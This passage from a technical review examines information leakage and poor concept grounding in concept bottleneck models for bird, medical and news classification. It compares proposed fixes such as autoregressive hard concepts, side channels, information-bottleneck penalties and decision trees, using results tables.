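Every score still rounds to the right answer, and a linear predictor with a cut-off of 1.2 on the sum now gets every case right. A complete concept list therefore removes the incentive to leak only if the label predictor can also compute the label from those concepts.

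To test this, Parisini and colleagues added non-linear terms to the label rules of three datasets and kept the label predictor linear. Leakage rose in seven of nine comparisons, and a high λ generally did not prevent it. The toy data are a doubtful example because a linear predictor can compute the published rule. The label is 1 if the third concept and at least one of the other two are present, which is equivalent to c₁ + c₂ + 2c₃ ≥ 3. The 69% accuracy they report for a linear predictor may therefore reflect how they trained it.

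Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that small networks also cause leakage. When they reduced the size of the concept predictor or the label predictor, the OIS rose and concept accuracy fell. But the OIS also rises when concept scores contain too little information, so the increase could come from poor concept learning rather than leakage.

They had clearer evidence that misleading cues in the data make leakage worse. They gave 75% of the training images a background colour that depended on the label. On images without the colours, the model still recognised the concepts about as well as a model trained on clean data, but it often got the label wrong. The label depended only on the concepts, so the concept scores had probably also carried information about the background colour.

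### Why leakage does not reach zero as λ grows

As λ rises, leakage falls, then levels off at a minimum above zero. One reason is that a larger λ makes joint training more like sequential training, which also leaks. A weak code can also persist at high λ because it adds little concept loss. Annotation errors and legitimate uncertainty can raise the measured minimum even when there is no code.

Raising λ further can reduce task accuracy and increase leakage. On the toy data, only three of five training runs exceeded 90% task accuracy at λ = 10, 20 or 50. On 3dshapes, leakage rose again to well above its minimum. Parisini and colleagues attribute both problems to the model learning concepts at the expense of the task, which explains the lost accuracy better than the renewed leakage. They recommend using CTL and ICL to find the range of λ in which leakage is lowest, which depends on the dataset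 and the form of the concepts.

### Concept embedding models

Concept embedding models need different measures because the label predictor receives a vector for each concept instead of a single score. Estimates of mutual information have a bias that depends on the number of dimensions, so subtracting the information in a yes/no concept from that in a vector would be misleading. Parisini and colleagues therefore measure the vectors' information about the label without subtracting a baseline, and compare the results between concept embedding models.

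Task accuracy rose with the amount of label information in the vectors and was unrelated to concept accuracy. This suggests that much of the task accuracy comes from leakage, which the models' designers partly intended.

Raising λ helps in an ordinary bottleneck, but here it made the vectors more informative about other concepts as well as their own. Some of the added information about other concepts may be legitimate where the true concepts are correlated, because the measure doesn't subtract their natural overlap. Meanwhile, CTL and ICL for the displayed probabilities fell. A developer who checked only those probabilities would conclude that the model had improved, even though the vectors that determine its predictions contained more information about other concepts.

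Corrections can also be misleading, because a concept embedding model can have a perfect intervention score and still leak heavily. Its training includes corrections, so it can learn to put more label information into whichever vector, "present" or "absent", matches the truth. Parisini and colleagues call this alignment leakage and found it on the toy data and the bird dataset, but not on the other three datasets. When this happens, correcting "curved beak" may improve the prediction because the chosen vector contains a better clue to the species, regardless of what the label predictor has learned about beaks.

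## Do concept scores rest on the evidence a person would look for?

A model that displays "curved beak: 0.95" next to a species name may not have used that score to name the species, or may not have computed it from the beak, though a reader would probably assume it did both. A concept embedding model, for example, can name the species from its vectors rather than the displayed scores. Another model may use only the scores but compute the beak score by recognising the species from its plumage and reporting the beak that species usually has. Such a score has poor grounding, because it doesn't depend on what a person would look at to recognise the concept.

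A concept score can rest on the wrong evidence without any leakage. Suppose every crow in a dataset has black wings and no other bird does. A unit that detects crow beaks then gives the same "black wing" score as a unit that detects black wings, so no measure based on mutual information can distinguish the two. Their scores would differ only on a bird that breaks this pattern, such as a crow with white wings.

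Saralajew and colleagues argue that poor grounding also undermines interventions. If the label predictor has learned to treat the "curved beak" score as general evidence about the species, a person who corrects the score after inspecting the beak unknowingly changes that general evidence. Saralajew and colleagues did not test interventions directly, but they checked for both faults on the bird dataset.

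### Labels that describe the species, not the photograph

Saralajew and colleagues compared the species-level labels, set by majority vote, with the labels annotators gave each photograph. The two agreed on about 82% of image–concept pairs. Keeping only the pairs where the annotator was most certain, about 55% of the total, raised agreement to just 84%, so annotator uncertainty explains little of the mismatch.

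Some of the disagreement comes from body parts that are hidden or too small to see. But in almost two thirds of the disagreements, the annotator saw a concept that the species-level label marks as absent. Majority voting erases differences within a species. If 60% of the photographs show black males and the rest show brown females, the females' "true" concepts will include black plumage. Shin and colleagues warn that it can harm fairness. The annotators also made mistakes, such as recording tail features in photographs that show only a head. *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) found that the per-photograph and species-level labels agreed only 57.5% of the time for 17 of the attributes.

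A network that recognizes the species and outputs that species' attribute list, instead of detecting each attribute in the image, can predict black legs for a crow whose legs are behind a branch, and the prediction will match the label. A network that predicted exactly what the annotators saw would score only about 82%.

The joint models in the audit had a concept accuracy of 94.8% and named the right species 72.6% of the time. A model that only identified the species and looked up its concepts could produce both figures if the wrongly chosen species shared 81% of their concepts with the right ones. This is plausible because networks tend to confuse similar birds. Against the per-photograph annotations, the same joint models were right on 81% of pairs, about what a perfect look-up would score. This suggests look-up but doesn't establish it, because joint models trained on those annotations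 did no better (80%), so annotation noise may limit any model to about this level.

The annotated concepts also contain too little information to explain the models' species accuracy. Standard concept models exceed 70%, while the best of three kinds of classifier using the per-photograph concepts reached only the 37.5% mentioned earlier. Saralajew and colleagues treat this figure as a reference point, not a ceiling, partly because a network may detect graded differences, such as an exact shade of brown, that yes/no answers leave out.

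### Whether the displayed scores determine the prediction

To test whether models use information beyond their displayed concept scores, Saralajew and colleagues trained joint bottlenecks and concept embedding models, then fitted linear probes to predict the species from those scores alone. If a probe does much worse than the model, the model is probably using other information.

| Model | Training labels | Concept accuracy | Model's species accuracy | Probe on scores | Probe on rounded scores |
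|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | species-level | 94.8% | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% |
| Concept embedding | species-level | 94.9% | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% |
| Joint | per-photograph | 80.2% | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% |
| Concept embedding | per-photograph | 79.8% | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% |

For the concept embedding models, a probe on the displayed scores falls short of the models' own accuracy by 7 points with species-level labels and by 15 with per-photograph labels, so the scores don't fully account for the predictions. The missing information is in the vectors, since probes on those reached 75.0% and 68.6% respectively, close to the models' accuracy.

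The gaps for the joint models are only 3.6 and 1.0 points. An ordinary bottleneck predicts the label only from its scores, so these gaps probably arise because the probe and the model's own label predictor learned differently. Saralajew and colleagues also consider this cause.

The joint models use their concept scores, but the scores contain information they shouldn't. After training on per-photograph labels, the scores were poor at separating photographs with an annotated concept from those without it, with an average AUC of 0.64. Yet a probe could correctly predict the species from these scores 57% of the time, far more often than from the annotators' concept labels.

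### Shrinking the image region behind each score

To find out how species information gets into the scores, Saralajew and colleagues built a series of models that differ in a few design choices. For each concept, the network compares the features at every position in the image with a learned direction and keeps the best match:

```
s_i(x)  =  max over positions (u,v) of  cos( z_i(u,v), p_i )
```

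Here z_i(u,v) is the feature vector for concept i at position (u,v), and p_i is the learned direction for that concept. Most of the models were trained on the species-level concepts without the label loss. A linear probe then predicted the species from the frozen concept scores, so no model could bypass the scores.

The most important choice was how much of the image can affect the features at each position. In an ordinary network such as ResNet50, those features can depend on most or all of the photograph. In a BagNet, they depend only on a small square patch. A patch 33 pixels wide covers about 2% of the area of these images, which are 224 pixels wide.

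| Region behind each position | Training | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy of probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | concepts only | 95.8% | 72% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | concepts only | 90.4% | 43% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | concepts only | 84.0% | 32% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | concepts only | 76.2% | 16% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | joint | 70.6% | 55% |

Shrinking the view from the whole image to 33-pixel patches lowers species accuracy by 29 points but concept accuracy by only about 5, so most of the concepts don't need the wider view. Species accuracy is 32% with 17-pixel patches, and 25% with 33-pixel patches and per-photograph labels, compared with the 37.5% that the annotations support. Very small patches can also cut off legitimate evidence, such as a shape or a wing pattern.

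Training the 33-pixel model jointly, by adding the label loss, raised the probe's accuracy at identifying species from the concept scores from 43% to 55%, but lowered concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%. Some of the lost concept accuracy may come from scores shifting relative to the yes/no cut-off. But the AUC, which doesn't depend on a cut-off, also fell from 0.83 to 0.72, so the scores did become worse at detecting their own concepts.

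The audit didn't include a jointly trained version of the whole-image model in this series, so it can't show how much the label loss adds in the usual case. The ordinary joint models above suggest that it adds little, since a probe on their scores reached 69%, compared with 72% for the whole-image model trained without the label loss. However, those models used a smaller network and uncropped photographs. Replacing ResNet50 with a BagNet may also change more than the patch size, so Saralajew and colleagues don't treat the drop from 72% to 43% as an exact causal effect.

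The length of the feature vector may also matter. A standard concept score is the dot product of a concept vector w and the feature vector g, w·g = ‖w‖ ‖g‖ cos θ, so a longer g can push many scores towards their extremes at once. In a standard bottleneck, the lengths of the two vectors explained 99.7% of the variation in scores. Fixing both lengths lowered concept accuracy only from 82.8% to 81.6%, but species accuracy fell from 40% to 3%. This suggests that the lengths carried information about the species that wasn't needed to predict the concepts. However, fixing the lengths also confines the scores to a narrow range, which may have made the species harder to learn.

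### Heads in place of wings and tails

In 2021, Margeloiu and colleagues had already questioned whether scores for bird concepts depend on the relevant parts of the image. They used saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a score. In their examples, the models predicted "wing pattern" and "leg colour" correctly, but the map for wing pattern covered the whole bird and the map for leg colour missed the legs. Independent models had the same problem as joint ones, so the label loss can't be the only cause. However, the examples cover only a few photographs, and Margeloiu and colleagues suspect that existing saliency methods are unsuited to concept bottlenecks.

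Huang, Song and colleagues (2024) ran a systematic version of this test in *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*. They drew a 90-pixel box around the peak of each concept's map and counted how often the annotated body part was inside. Ordinary bottlenecks scored between 11.7% and 26.2% across eight network designs. A model that builds its concept scores from learned local patterns scored between 42.4% and 70.5%, with similar or better species accuracy. The comparison probably favours this model, because it uses its maps to compute the concept scores, whereas the maps for ordinary bottlenecks came from an approximate saliency method.

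The BagNet models need no approximation, because each score comes from a single known patch. Saralajew and colleagues measured how often the centre of that patch was within about 34 pixels of the right body part:

| Body part | Species-level labels | Per-photograph labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head and beak | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

With species-level labels, the model predicted body, wing and tail concepts mainly from the head. A bird's head is often enough to identify its species, so even a small patch showing the head can be evidence for "black tail".

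Per-photograph labels weaken this shortcut, because two birds of the same species can now have different labels for the tail. The model still rarely found tails and legs, perhaps because they are small and at the edges of the bird. In a stricter test, Saralajew and colleagues took pairs of concepts such as "black wing" and "black tail" and checked whether the patch was closer to the correct part than to the other. It was closer 52% of the time with species-level labels and 57% with per-photograph labels, where chance is 50%. Both tests include only concepts that the model correctly reported as present, so they don't cover false alarms.

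### Hiding the relevant part

Another test of grounding, which works for any model, is to hide a body part and see whether the concept score changes. In one example from Huang and colleagues, removing a bird's head from the image lowered the probability of "grey forehead" only from 86.4% to 82.7%.

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* repeats this across the bird dataset by blacking out either the part a concept describes or an unrelated part. The table gives the average change in the concept's probability.

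| Model | Relevant part hidden | Unrelated part hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Bottleneck without human concept labels | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| Concept embedding | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| Probabilistic | 0.008 | 0.007 |

It made almost no difference which part was hidden. The paper recommends concept embedding and probabilistic models as a partial remedy, but their numbers on birds are smaller only because their scores respond less to any change. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*, similarly found that deleting the relevant region left scores at 87–90% of their original value in bottlenecks without human concept labels.

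The correlations in the bird data seem to be a large part of the problem. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* also tests drawings in which the shape at each position is independent of the others. In these drawings, hiding the relevant shape changed an ordinary bottleneck's score by 0.500, compared with only 0.052 for hiding an unrelated shape. A deliberate search for harmful changes outside the relevant region could still move the scores by 0.4 or more, but such searches can fool most neural networks.

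In the audit, Saralajew and colleagues blurred body parts instead of blacking them out. For the 33-pixel model, whose scores run from −1 to 1, blurring the body part a concept describes lowered its score by 0.44 on average, compared with about 0.28 for an unrelated part and 0.08 for a random area. Most of this sensitivity came from the head. Blurring the head lowered head-concept scores by 0.76, while blurring other parts lowered the scores of their concepts by only 0.14.

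Blurring the part a concept describes lowered the concept embedding model's probabilities by only 0.034, compared with 0.031 for blurring an unrelated part. But blurring the described part changed the predicted species in 19% of cases, and someone watching the concept scores would have seen almost no reason for the change. The logit can change more than the probability does, since a drop from 6 to 4 only moves the probability from 0.998 to 0.982, but the user sees the probability. Species-level labels also encourage the model to score concepts without relying on the visible part, because they mark a black tail as present whether or not the tail is in the picture.

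### Birds with one changed feature

In ordinary photographs, a bird's species and features nearly always go together, so we can't tell from a correct score which of them the model detected. Bader and colleagues separated them by generating 38,400 realistic bird images with one feature replaced, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. People recognised the new feature 94.0% of the time, compared with 34.3% for a joint model, 40.8% for an independent model and 45.7% for a concept embedding model. On ordinary bird photographs, the joint and independent models were both about 97% accurate on concepts. The joint model still predicted the original feature in 46% of the edited images.

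Training on per-photograph labels lowered recognition of the new feature to 27.1% for the joint model and 32.8% for the independent one. These models also marked the replaced feature as present less often, so they may have been less likely to mark any feature as present. The joint model did about six points worse than the independent one with either kind of label, which suggests that the label loss worsens a problem that exists without it. The artificial images may explain some of the errors, but people had little trouble with them.

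Ngo, Nguyen Duc and colleagues (2026), in *What You See Is What You Certify*, tested models on computer-drawn birds with new combinations of familiar parts. Each of the 50 classes has its own combination of five parts, and the training images left out ten classes. The models had a correct table of the parts in every class and named a class only if the predicted parts matched exactly one entry.

One model used a single network to predict all five parts from the whole image. It got 94–99% of parts right on familiar classes but only 26% of tails right on new classes. When it named a class for a new bird, it was wrong 93% of the time. A model that predicted each part from its own crop of the image was wrong 0.4% of the time.

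Ngo and colleagues then trained the whole-image model only on visible parts and ignored its predictions about parts that a separate detector couldn't find. Its error rate fell from 93% to 60%. With a separate whole-image network for each part, the same changes reduced the error rate from 33% to 5.6%, so sharing one network between concepts seems to contribute to the errors, as do the labels. Separate crops worked much less well on photographs of real traffic signs. When the model named an unfamiliar sign, it was still wrong 67% of the time, mostly because it misclassified the pictograms.

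## Which methods try to remove leakage, and what do they cost?

Training on separate crops changes the evidence behind a concept score. Most fixes for leakage instead limit what the score can pass on to the label predictor. They restrict the values a score can take, penalise extra information during training, or control which concepts can affect which predictions. These fixes may lower accuracy, lengthen training or narrow the model's range of uses, and some leakage can remain after each of them.

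### Hard concepts that depend on one another

Hard concepts are passed on as 0 or 1, so the model can't hide extra information in the decimals, but hard models tend to be less accurate than soft ones. Havasi and colleagues attribute the gap to concept lists that may be incomplete and to concept predictors that usually decide on each concept separately. Suppose an unclear photograph shows an animal with either fur or scales, and both are equally likely. A hard model that draws the two answers separately will get "both" a quarter of the time and "neither" another quarter, although the animal has exactly one. A soft model passes on two scores of 0.5, and its label predictor can learn what that pair means.

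Their solution is an autoregressive concept predictor, which decides on the concepts in order and takes the earlier answers into account:

```
p(c | x)  =  p(c₁ | x) × p(c₂ | x, c₁) × … × p(c_k | x, c₁, …, c_k−1)
```

To make a prediction, the model draws 200 complete sets of yes/no concepts and averages the label predictor's outputs. After drawing "fur", it almost never draws "scales" in the same set. The label predictor learns from true concepts, as in independent training.

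Correcting a late concept should also change the earlier ones, which takes an extra step. The model fixes the corrected value, samples the other concepts in order, and weights each sampled set by the probability it had assigned to the corrected value. If a person confirms that the animal has scales, every set that includes fur gets a weight near zero, so the predicted probability of fur falls too.

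Havasi and colleagues tested the model on birds and on hospital records. For the hospital records, the label is a warning score from 0 to 15, and fixed rules determine the 22 concepts, such as "severe fever", from a patient's vital signs. Both concept lists are complete. In the concept columns below, a case counts as right only if all its concepts are right.

| Model | Hospital: concepts | Hospital: label | Birds: concepts | Birds: label |
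|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint, soft, λ = 1 | 38.7% | 48.0% | 47.7% | 75.4% |
| Joint, soft, λ = 0.1 | 35.6% | 48.0% | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Joint, soft, λ = 0.01 | 32.1% | 47.9% | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Independent, soft | 38.7% | 45.9% | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Hard | 38.7% | 46.6% | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 41.0% | 48.5% | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The autoregressive model nearly matched the best joint model on the bird data and beat every joint model on the hospital data. It had the highest accuracy after corrections on both datasets, while corrections quickly made the joint and sequential models worse.

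Some of the improvement on birds must have another cause. The soft independent model and the ordinary hard model both train their concept predictors without the label loss, yet the hard one gets all the concepts right 20 percentage points more often. Havasi and colleagues trained the hard model for 150 passes through the data and the soft one for 60, which may explain much of the gap. They also gave the hard bird models a two-layer label predictor and the soft ones a linear one. The fairest comparison is between the two hard models, where the autoregressive predictor adds 13 points of concept accuracy and 2 points of label accuracy.

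Even that gain may come from identifying the species and filling in its list of attributes, rather than from detecting the concepts better. The model gets all 112 concepts right for 81.4% of the photographs and the species right for 81.7%, and the two figures would be this close if it used such look-up. An autoregressive predictor makes look-up easier because a few early answers can narrow down the species, and the remaining answers then follow from the list.

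The extra computation is considerable. An autoregressive model took seven times as long to train on the hospital data. On the bird data, training took about 4.6 hours, compared with 53 minutes for a soft model.

### A side channel for what the concepts lack

Better treatment of dependent concepts cannot supply information that the concept list omits. For that, Havasi and colleagues add a side channel of unnamed yes/no units, z, with 20 units for the hospital data and 100 for birds. The model maximises

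```
log p(c | x)  +  log E[ p(y | c, z) ],    with z drawn from p(z | x)
```

During training, the label predictor receives the true named concepts, so information those concepts lack can reach the predictor only through z. The gradient cannot pass through a yes/no draw, so training makes draws more likely when they lead to good label predictions.

A small additional network learns which values of z usually accompany a given set of named concepts. Using its guesses in place of the real z removes what the side channel learned from the input, so a user can compare predictions with and without that information. The comparison also gives an estimate of how complete the concept list is:

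```
C  =  I(y; c) / I(y; c, x)
```

In the first set of invented knees, the true spur carried 0.28 bits about severity and the x-ray carried the full bit, so C would be 0.28. A complete list has a C of 1.

When Havasi and colleagues trained on only some of the concepts, the side channel raised the hard model's accuracy to that of a soft joint model. Without the side channel's information, accuracy fell back to that of a plain hard model. On the hospital data, corrections worked as well as in a model trained with every concept. On birds, they were less effective when the model was trained on only one or two groups of concepts.

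*Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* is more critical, arguing that a side channel sacrifices both interpretability and the ability to intervene. Havasi and colleagues' measurements don't support such a general claim about interventions. But the objection about interpretability holds, because the side channel's 100 yes/no units can encode more than enough information to identify 200 species. The side channel keeps the missing information out of the named scores but doesn't make that information interpretable.

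### Hard concepts that matter only to some classes

Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models*, start from the finding that yes/no concepts can leak too. A label predictor with access to every concept can use irrelevant ones to separate classes with the same relevant ones. For example, if the concept predictor wrongly reports "webbed feet" more often for one sparrow species than for another, the label predictor might use that error to tell them apart.

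Sun and colleagues' model, SupCBM, has two levels of concepts. One level names something visible, such as a beak, and the other describes it, for example as curved. Each class has its own subset of concepts, and a matrix links concepts to classes so that the prediction depends on the relevant ones. They report that this design significantly reduces leakage.

The restriction helps only if the concepts are sound. De Santis and colleagues showed with VLG-CBM that a concept assigned to a single class can become just another label for that class, even if the concept is as nonsensical as "bird pizza". A matrix that limits each class to its assigned concepts would not exclude such a concept. The design also requires a person or a language model to decide in advance which concepts matter for which class.

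Limiting the possible values can also reduce leakage in concept embedding models, whose vectors can carry far more information than a single score. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Benign Leakage in Static Concept Embedding Models* uses vector quantization, which replaces a vector computed from the image with the nearest entry in a learned list. If a concept has one entry for "present" and one for "absent", its vector gives the label predictor no more information than a yes/no answer would.

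### A penalty on everything except the concept

A penalty in the training loss can discourage the network from including extra information in its scores, whereas rounding discards that information after the network has computed it. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, by Almudévar and colleagues, proposes Minimal Concept Bottleneck Models, which add such a penalty. It is meant to make each score ĉⱼ satisfy I(ĉⱼ; x | cⱼ) = 0, so once we know whether a knee has a spur, the rest of the x-ray should not help us predict the spur score any better.

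The penalty comes from the information bottleneck, an older technique that limits how much a representation retains about its input. Penalising all such information would also penalise the concept, so the condition on cⱼ exempts it. The remaining quantity leads to a usable penalty in three steps:

```
I(ĉⱼ; x | cⱼ)  =  E[ KL( p(ĉⱼ | x) ‖ p(ĉⱼ | cⱼ) ) ]        (1)

               ≤  E[ KL( p(ĉⱼ | x) ‖ q(ĉⱼ | cⱼ) ) ]        (2)

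               =  E[ ( μⱼ(x) − mⱼ(cⱼ) )² ] / 2σ²           (3)
```

The scores here include random noise, so each image produces a distribution of scores. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only if they are the same. Line 1 compares the scores for one image with the scores for all images that have the same true concept value. If the two distributions always match, the score contains no information about the image beyond that concept value.

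The second distribution in line 1 is hard to compute because it averages over all those images. Line 2 replaces it with a simpler distribution, q. This can only increase the result, so the penalty never understates the extra information. Line 3 follows if both distributions are bell curves with the same spread, σ. Then μⱼ(x) is the average score for the image, and mⱼ(cⱼ) is a fixed target for the concept value. The penalty is the squared distance between the average score and the target, divided by twice the noise variance.

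For the invented knees that all have a spur, suppose the target for "spur present" is 3, with σ = 1. A code that averages 2 for mild knees and 4 for severe knees adds a penalty of 0.5 nats. Because of the noise, the code can carry only about 0.34 nats of information about severity, so it reduces label loss by less than the penalty it adds. Moving the two averages closer together lowers the penalty but also makes the scores harder to distinguish.

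The same holds for any code when the image clearly shows the concepts. A code reduces the label loss by at most the extra information it carries, and the penalty is at least as large as that information, so no code lowers the total loss if the penalty has a weight of 1 or more. The ordinary concept loss gives no such guarantee at any λ. The sum of the penalties across concepts also limits the extra information in all the scores together, so spreading a code thinly across the scores does not avoid the penalty.

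If the concept list is incomplete, the penalty blocks the missing information, so task accuracy should fall. The penalty does not remove information that comes from real uncertainty. When the image doesn't show whether there is a spur, the best score lies between the two targets, and a label predictor can still learn that such scores are more common in severe cases. The penalty also doesn't improve grounding, since the earlier "black wing" unit that actually detects crow beaks would satisfy it perfectly.

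### A penalty on information about the label

*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, by Moreau and colleagues, penalises only extra information about the label. The penalty is a version of CTL, the concepts-task leakage score of Parisini and colleagues:

```
L_leak  =  [ ( Î(ĉ_i; y) − Î(c_i; y) ) / H(y) ]²
```

Moreau and colleagues estimate mutual information by placing a small bell curve on every score and adding the curves up to get a smooth density. This gives training a useful gradient, which sorting scores into bins would not, because a small change in a score usually leaves it in the same bin. They compute one density for each class and one for all classes together, and the estimate rises as these densities diverge. The loss squares the difference between the label information in the scores and in the true concept, so it penalises scores that carry less than the true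 concept as well as those that carry more. The weight of the loss grows from 0 to its full value during training, so that the model can learn the concepts first.

In one example with news articles, those about food, music and technology at first had different typical scores for the concept "athletic performance", although all three topics have equally little to do with athletics. Later in training, the three score distributions overlapped almost completely.

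The second part of the method is a more flexible label predictor, a single layer of a Kolmogorov-Arnold network (KAN). It passes each concept score through a learned curve and adds up the results, whereas a linear predictor multiplies each score by a fixed weight. Moreau and colleagues tested the two parts on the news articles.

| Change | CTL | Concept error | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear label predictor → KAN | 0.208 → 0.145 | 0.220 → 0.107 | 98.11% → 98.04% |
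| No leakage loss → leakage loss | 0.279 → 0.075 | 0.170 → 0.158 | 98.18% → 97.97% |

Each figure seems to be an average over models with and without the other change, since the two rows have the same overall mean. The leakage loss removes 73% of the measured leakage and lowers accuracy by 0.2 points, while the KAN removes 30% and halves the concept error. The KAN's benefit probably depends on the graded concept values in this dataset. If concepts are only yes or no, a straight line can match any curve at those two values, so the KAN still can't represent a label such as "exactly one of two concepts is present".

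The complete method has lower CTL than the independent model in seven of eight comparisons. The exception is the bird data with the larger of two CLIP encoders. The bird tests use only 15 species and add a written description of each bird.

| Data and encoder | Model | Task accuracy | Concept error | CTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, smaller | Independent | 86.6% | 0.043 | 0.028 |
| AG News, smaller | Leakage loss and KAN | 90.6% | 0.056 | 0.005 |
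| Birds, smaller | Independent | 66.2% | 0.121 | 0.032 |
| Birds, smaller | Leakage loss and KAN | 79.3% | 0.200 | 0.026 |
| Birds, larger | Independent | 72.3% | 0.081 | 0.025 |
| Birds, larger | Leakage loss and KAN | 85.3% | 0.273 | 0.045 |

On birds, the method is 13 points more accurate than the independent model but less faithful to the annotated concepts. It is also 10 to 12 points less accurate than a network without a bottleneck. With the larger encoder, the method's higher CTL suggests that leakage may account for some of its accuracy advantage over the independent model.

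A low CTL is weaker evidence here than elsewhere because the training minimises it. CTL can also miss small hints spread over many concepts. The full method's average CTL is 0.005 on the news data, which have 195 concepts, so such hints could together supply up to 195 × 0.005, or 98%, of the label's entropy. The "true" concept values also come from similarities between text and image vectors, so any label information in those similarities doesn't count as leakage.

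Correcting the predicted concepts is a better check, since the method doesn't train on corrections. On the news articles, Moreau and colleagues replaced more and more predicted concepts with the annotated values, and the method was the only one of four that kept improving. The independent model improved at first, then levelled off and became slightly worse.

### Separating the factors and refusing unfamiliar inputs

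In *GlanceNets*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2022) treat leakage as a failure of alignment. They call a representation interpretable if its units match the factors that generated the data. In drawings of coloured shapes, for instance, one unit should follow colour and another shape.

A GlanceNet contains a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an input into a small set of numbers and learns to reconstruct the input from them. According to *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023), only some of these numbers go to a linear label predictor. The others help reconstruct the image, so they can hold its remaining details without affecting the label. In Mahinpei and colleagues' model, by contrast, the label predictor used the unlabelled unit along with the named ones.

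The model also checks whether an input resembles its training data, and gives no prediction if it doesn't. This addresses the kind of leakage seen in the odd-or-even test. If a model has learned "is a 4" and "is a 5" only from fours and fives, refusing to classify a seven prevents the label predictor from using the seven's scores for those two concepts.

With concept annotations, GlanceNets matched the underlying factors better than earlier concept models. But people may not have a word for every factor that generated the data. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* lists this among the major downsides of GlanceNets, along with the need for a moderate number of annotations. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* adds that the refusal step relies on assumptions about how the data are distributed. Refusal also means that a clinic would get no grade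 for an unusual x-ray. It offers no protection on familiar inputs, where preventing leakage depends on how well the units match their concepts.

### Decision trees that show where leakage enters

In the tree-based paper, Ragkousis and Parbhoo allow leakage but confine it to places where a user can see it. They first train a decision tree on the true yes/no concepts. The tree checks one concept at a time, such as whether the bird has a red crown, until it reaches a leaf that names a species. Two species with the same concept values end up in the same leaf.

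For each leaf, Ragkousis and Parbhoo then try to grow a second, smaller tree. This tree can use soft scores for the concepts on the path to that leaf, but only yes/no values for the others. Both trees need the same minimum number of examples per leaf, so any useful new split in the second tree must come from the decimals in the soft scores. The drop in label entropy at that split measures the leakage in bits.

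In one example, the first tree cannot separate red-bellied from red-headed woodpeckers. The second separates them by whether the probability of a "solid breast pattern" is above 70%. A user can see that this split depends on the concept predictor's confidence and may decide to ignore the split.

A small test with the digits 6, 8 and 9 used three shape concepts (length, thickness and width) and an initial tree with fifteen leaves. Scores from a sequentially trained model extended three of the leaves, while scores from a jointly trained model extended six. In the largest sequential extension, a split on "large length" leaked 0.23 bits and raised accuracy from 45% to 58%. At the same leaf, the joint model's scores leaked 0.97 bits and raised accuracy to 81%.

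Confining leakage this way can greatly reduce accuracy. The bird results below come from models with only 45 of the 112 concepts.

| Label predictor and concept scores | Task accuracy on birds |
|---|---|
| Tree, yes/no concepts | 46.5% |
| Tree, soft scores only in extended leaves, sequential | 47.4% |
| Tree, soft scores throughout, sequential | 55.6% |
| Tree, soft scores only in extended leaves, joint with λ = 100 | 56.3% |
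| Tree, soft scores only in extended leaves, joint with λ = 0.1 | 56.6% |
| Network without a bottleneck | 84.4% |

With sequential scores, the restricted tree recovers only 0.9 of the 9.1 points that unrestricted soft scores add. With joint scores, it is about as accurate as the unrestricted sequential tree, even at λ = 100, which suggests that joint scores still contain a good deal of species information when the concept weight is high. The comparison isn't exact, because Ragkousis and Parbhoo calibrated the sequential probabilities but not the joint ones.

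The method detects only leakage that a tree can use in a few splits on concepts along the path. It doesn't examine the yes/no answers, so if a concept predictor reported a spur for exactly the severe knees, the second tree would not show it. Like rounding, the method also can't distinguish hidden information from real uncertainty, so a split on a soft score may reflect an unclear image.

### Fewer concepts for each decision

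*Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026) also uses a tree, but its tree divides the classes into ever smaller groups. The model uses a frozen CLIP encoder and needs no annotated concepts. For a photograph of a cat, the first step might choose between animals and vehicles, and later steps between kinds of animal. Each step has its own short list of concepts, so vehicle concepts cannot affect the choice between a cat and a dog. In a flat model, which uses all concepts at once, the evidence for one cat included "vehicle body paint".

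The tree multiplies the probabilities of the choices on the way to each class, and training adjusts the weights of the concepts at each step. Wang and Paschke argue that this makes random concepts less useful. Suppose that the encoder describes images with d numbers, that a linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly, and that the tree has m decision points. According to their proposition, random concepts preserve that separation under the following conditions:

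```
flat bottleneck:    total number of concepts of order d
tree:               of order d at every decision point, so of order m × d in total
```

A tree needs more random concepts than a flat model because each decision point needs its own concepts for its own problem. The main experiments use 512 numbers and four decision points, so, ignoring constants, a flat model would need about 512 random concepts and a tree about 2,048.

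The proposition describes what guarantees perfect separation, but high accuracy takes far fewer concepts. With 64 random phrases, a flat model was about 90% accurate on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The table compares random and meaningful concepts when both designs have the same total number of concepts. The flat model with meaningful concepts is LaBo, an earlier method whose concepts come from a language model.

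| Data | Flat, random | Flat, meaningful | Tree, random | Tree, meaningful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 60 concepts | 89.2% | 90.9% | 76.5% | 91.6% |
| Birds, 400 concepts | 52.2% | 65.1% | 47.1% | 65.7% |
| TinyImageNet, 400 concepts | 68.8% | 69.9% | 64.9% | 70.8% |

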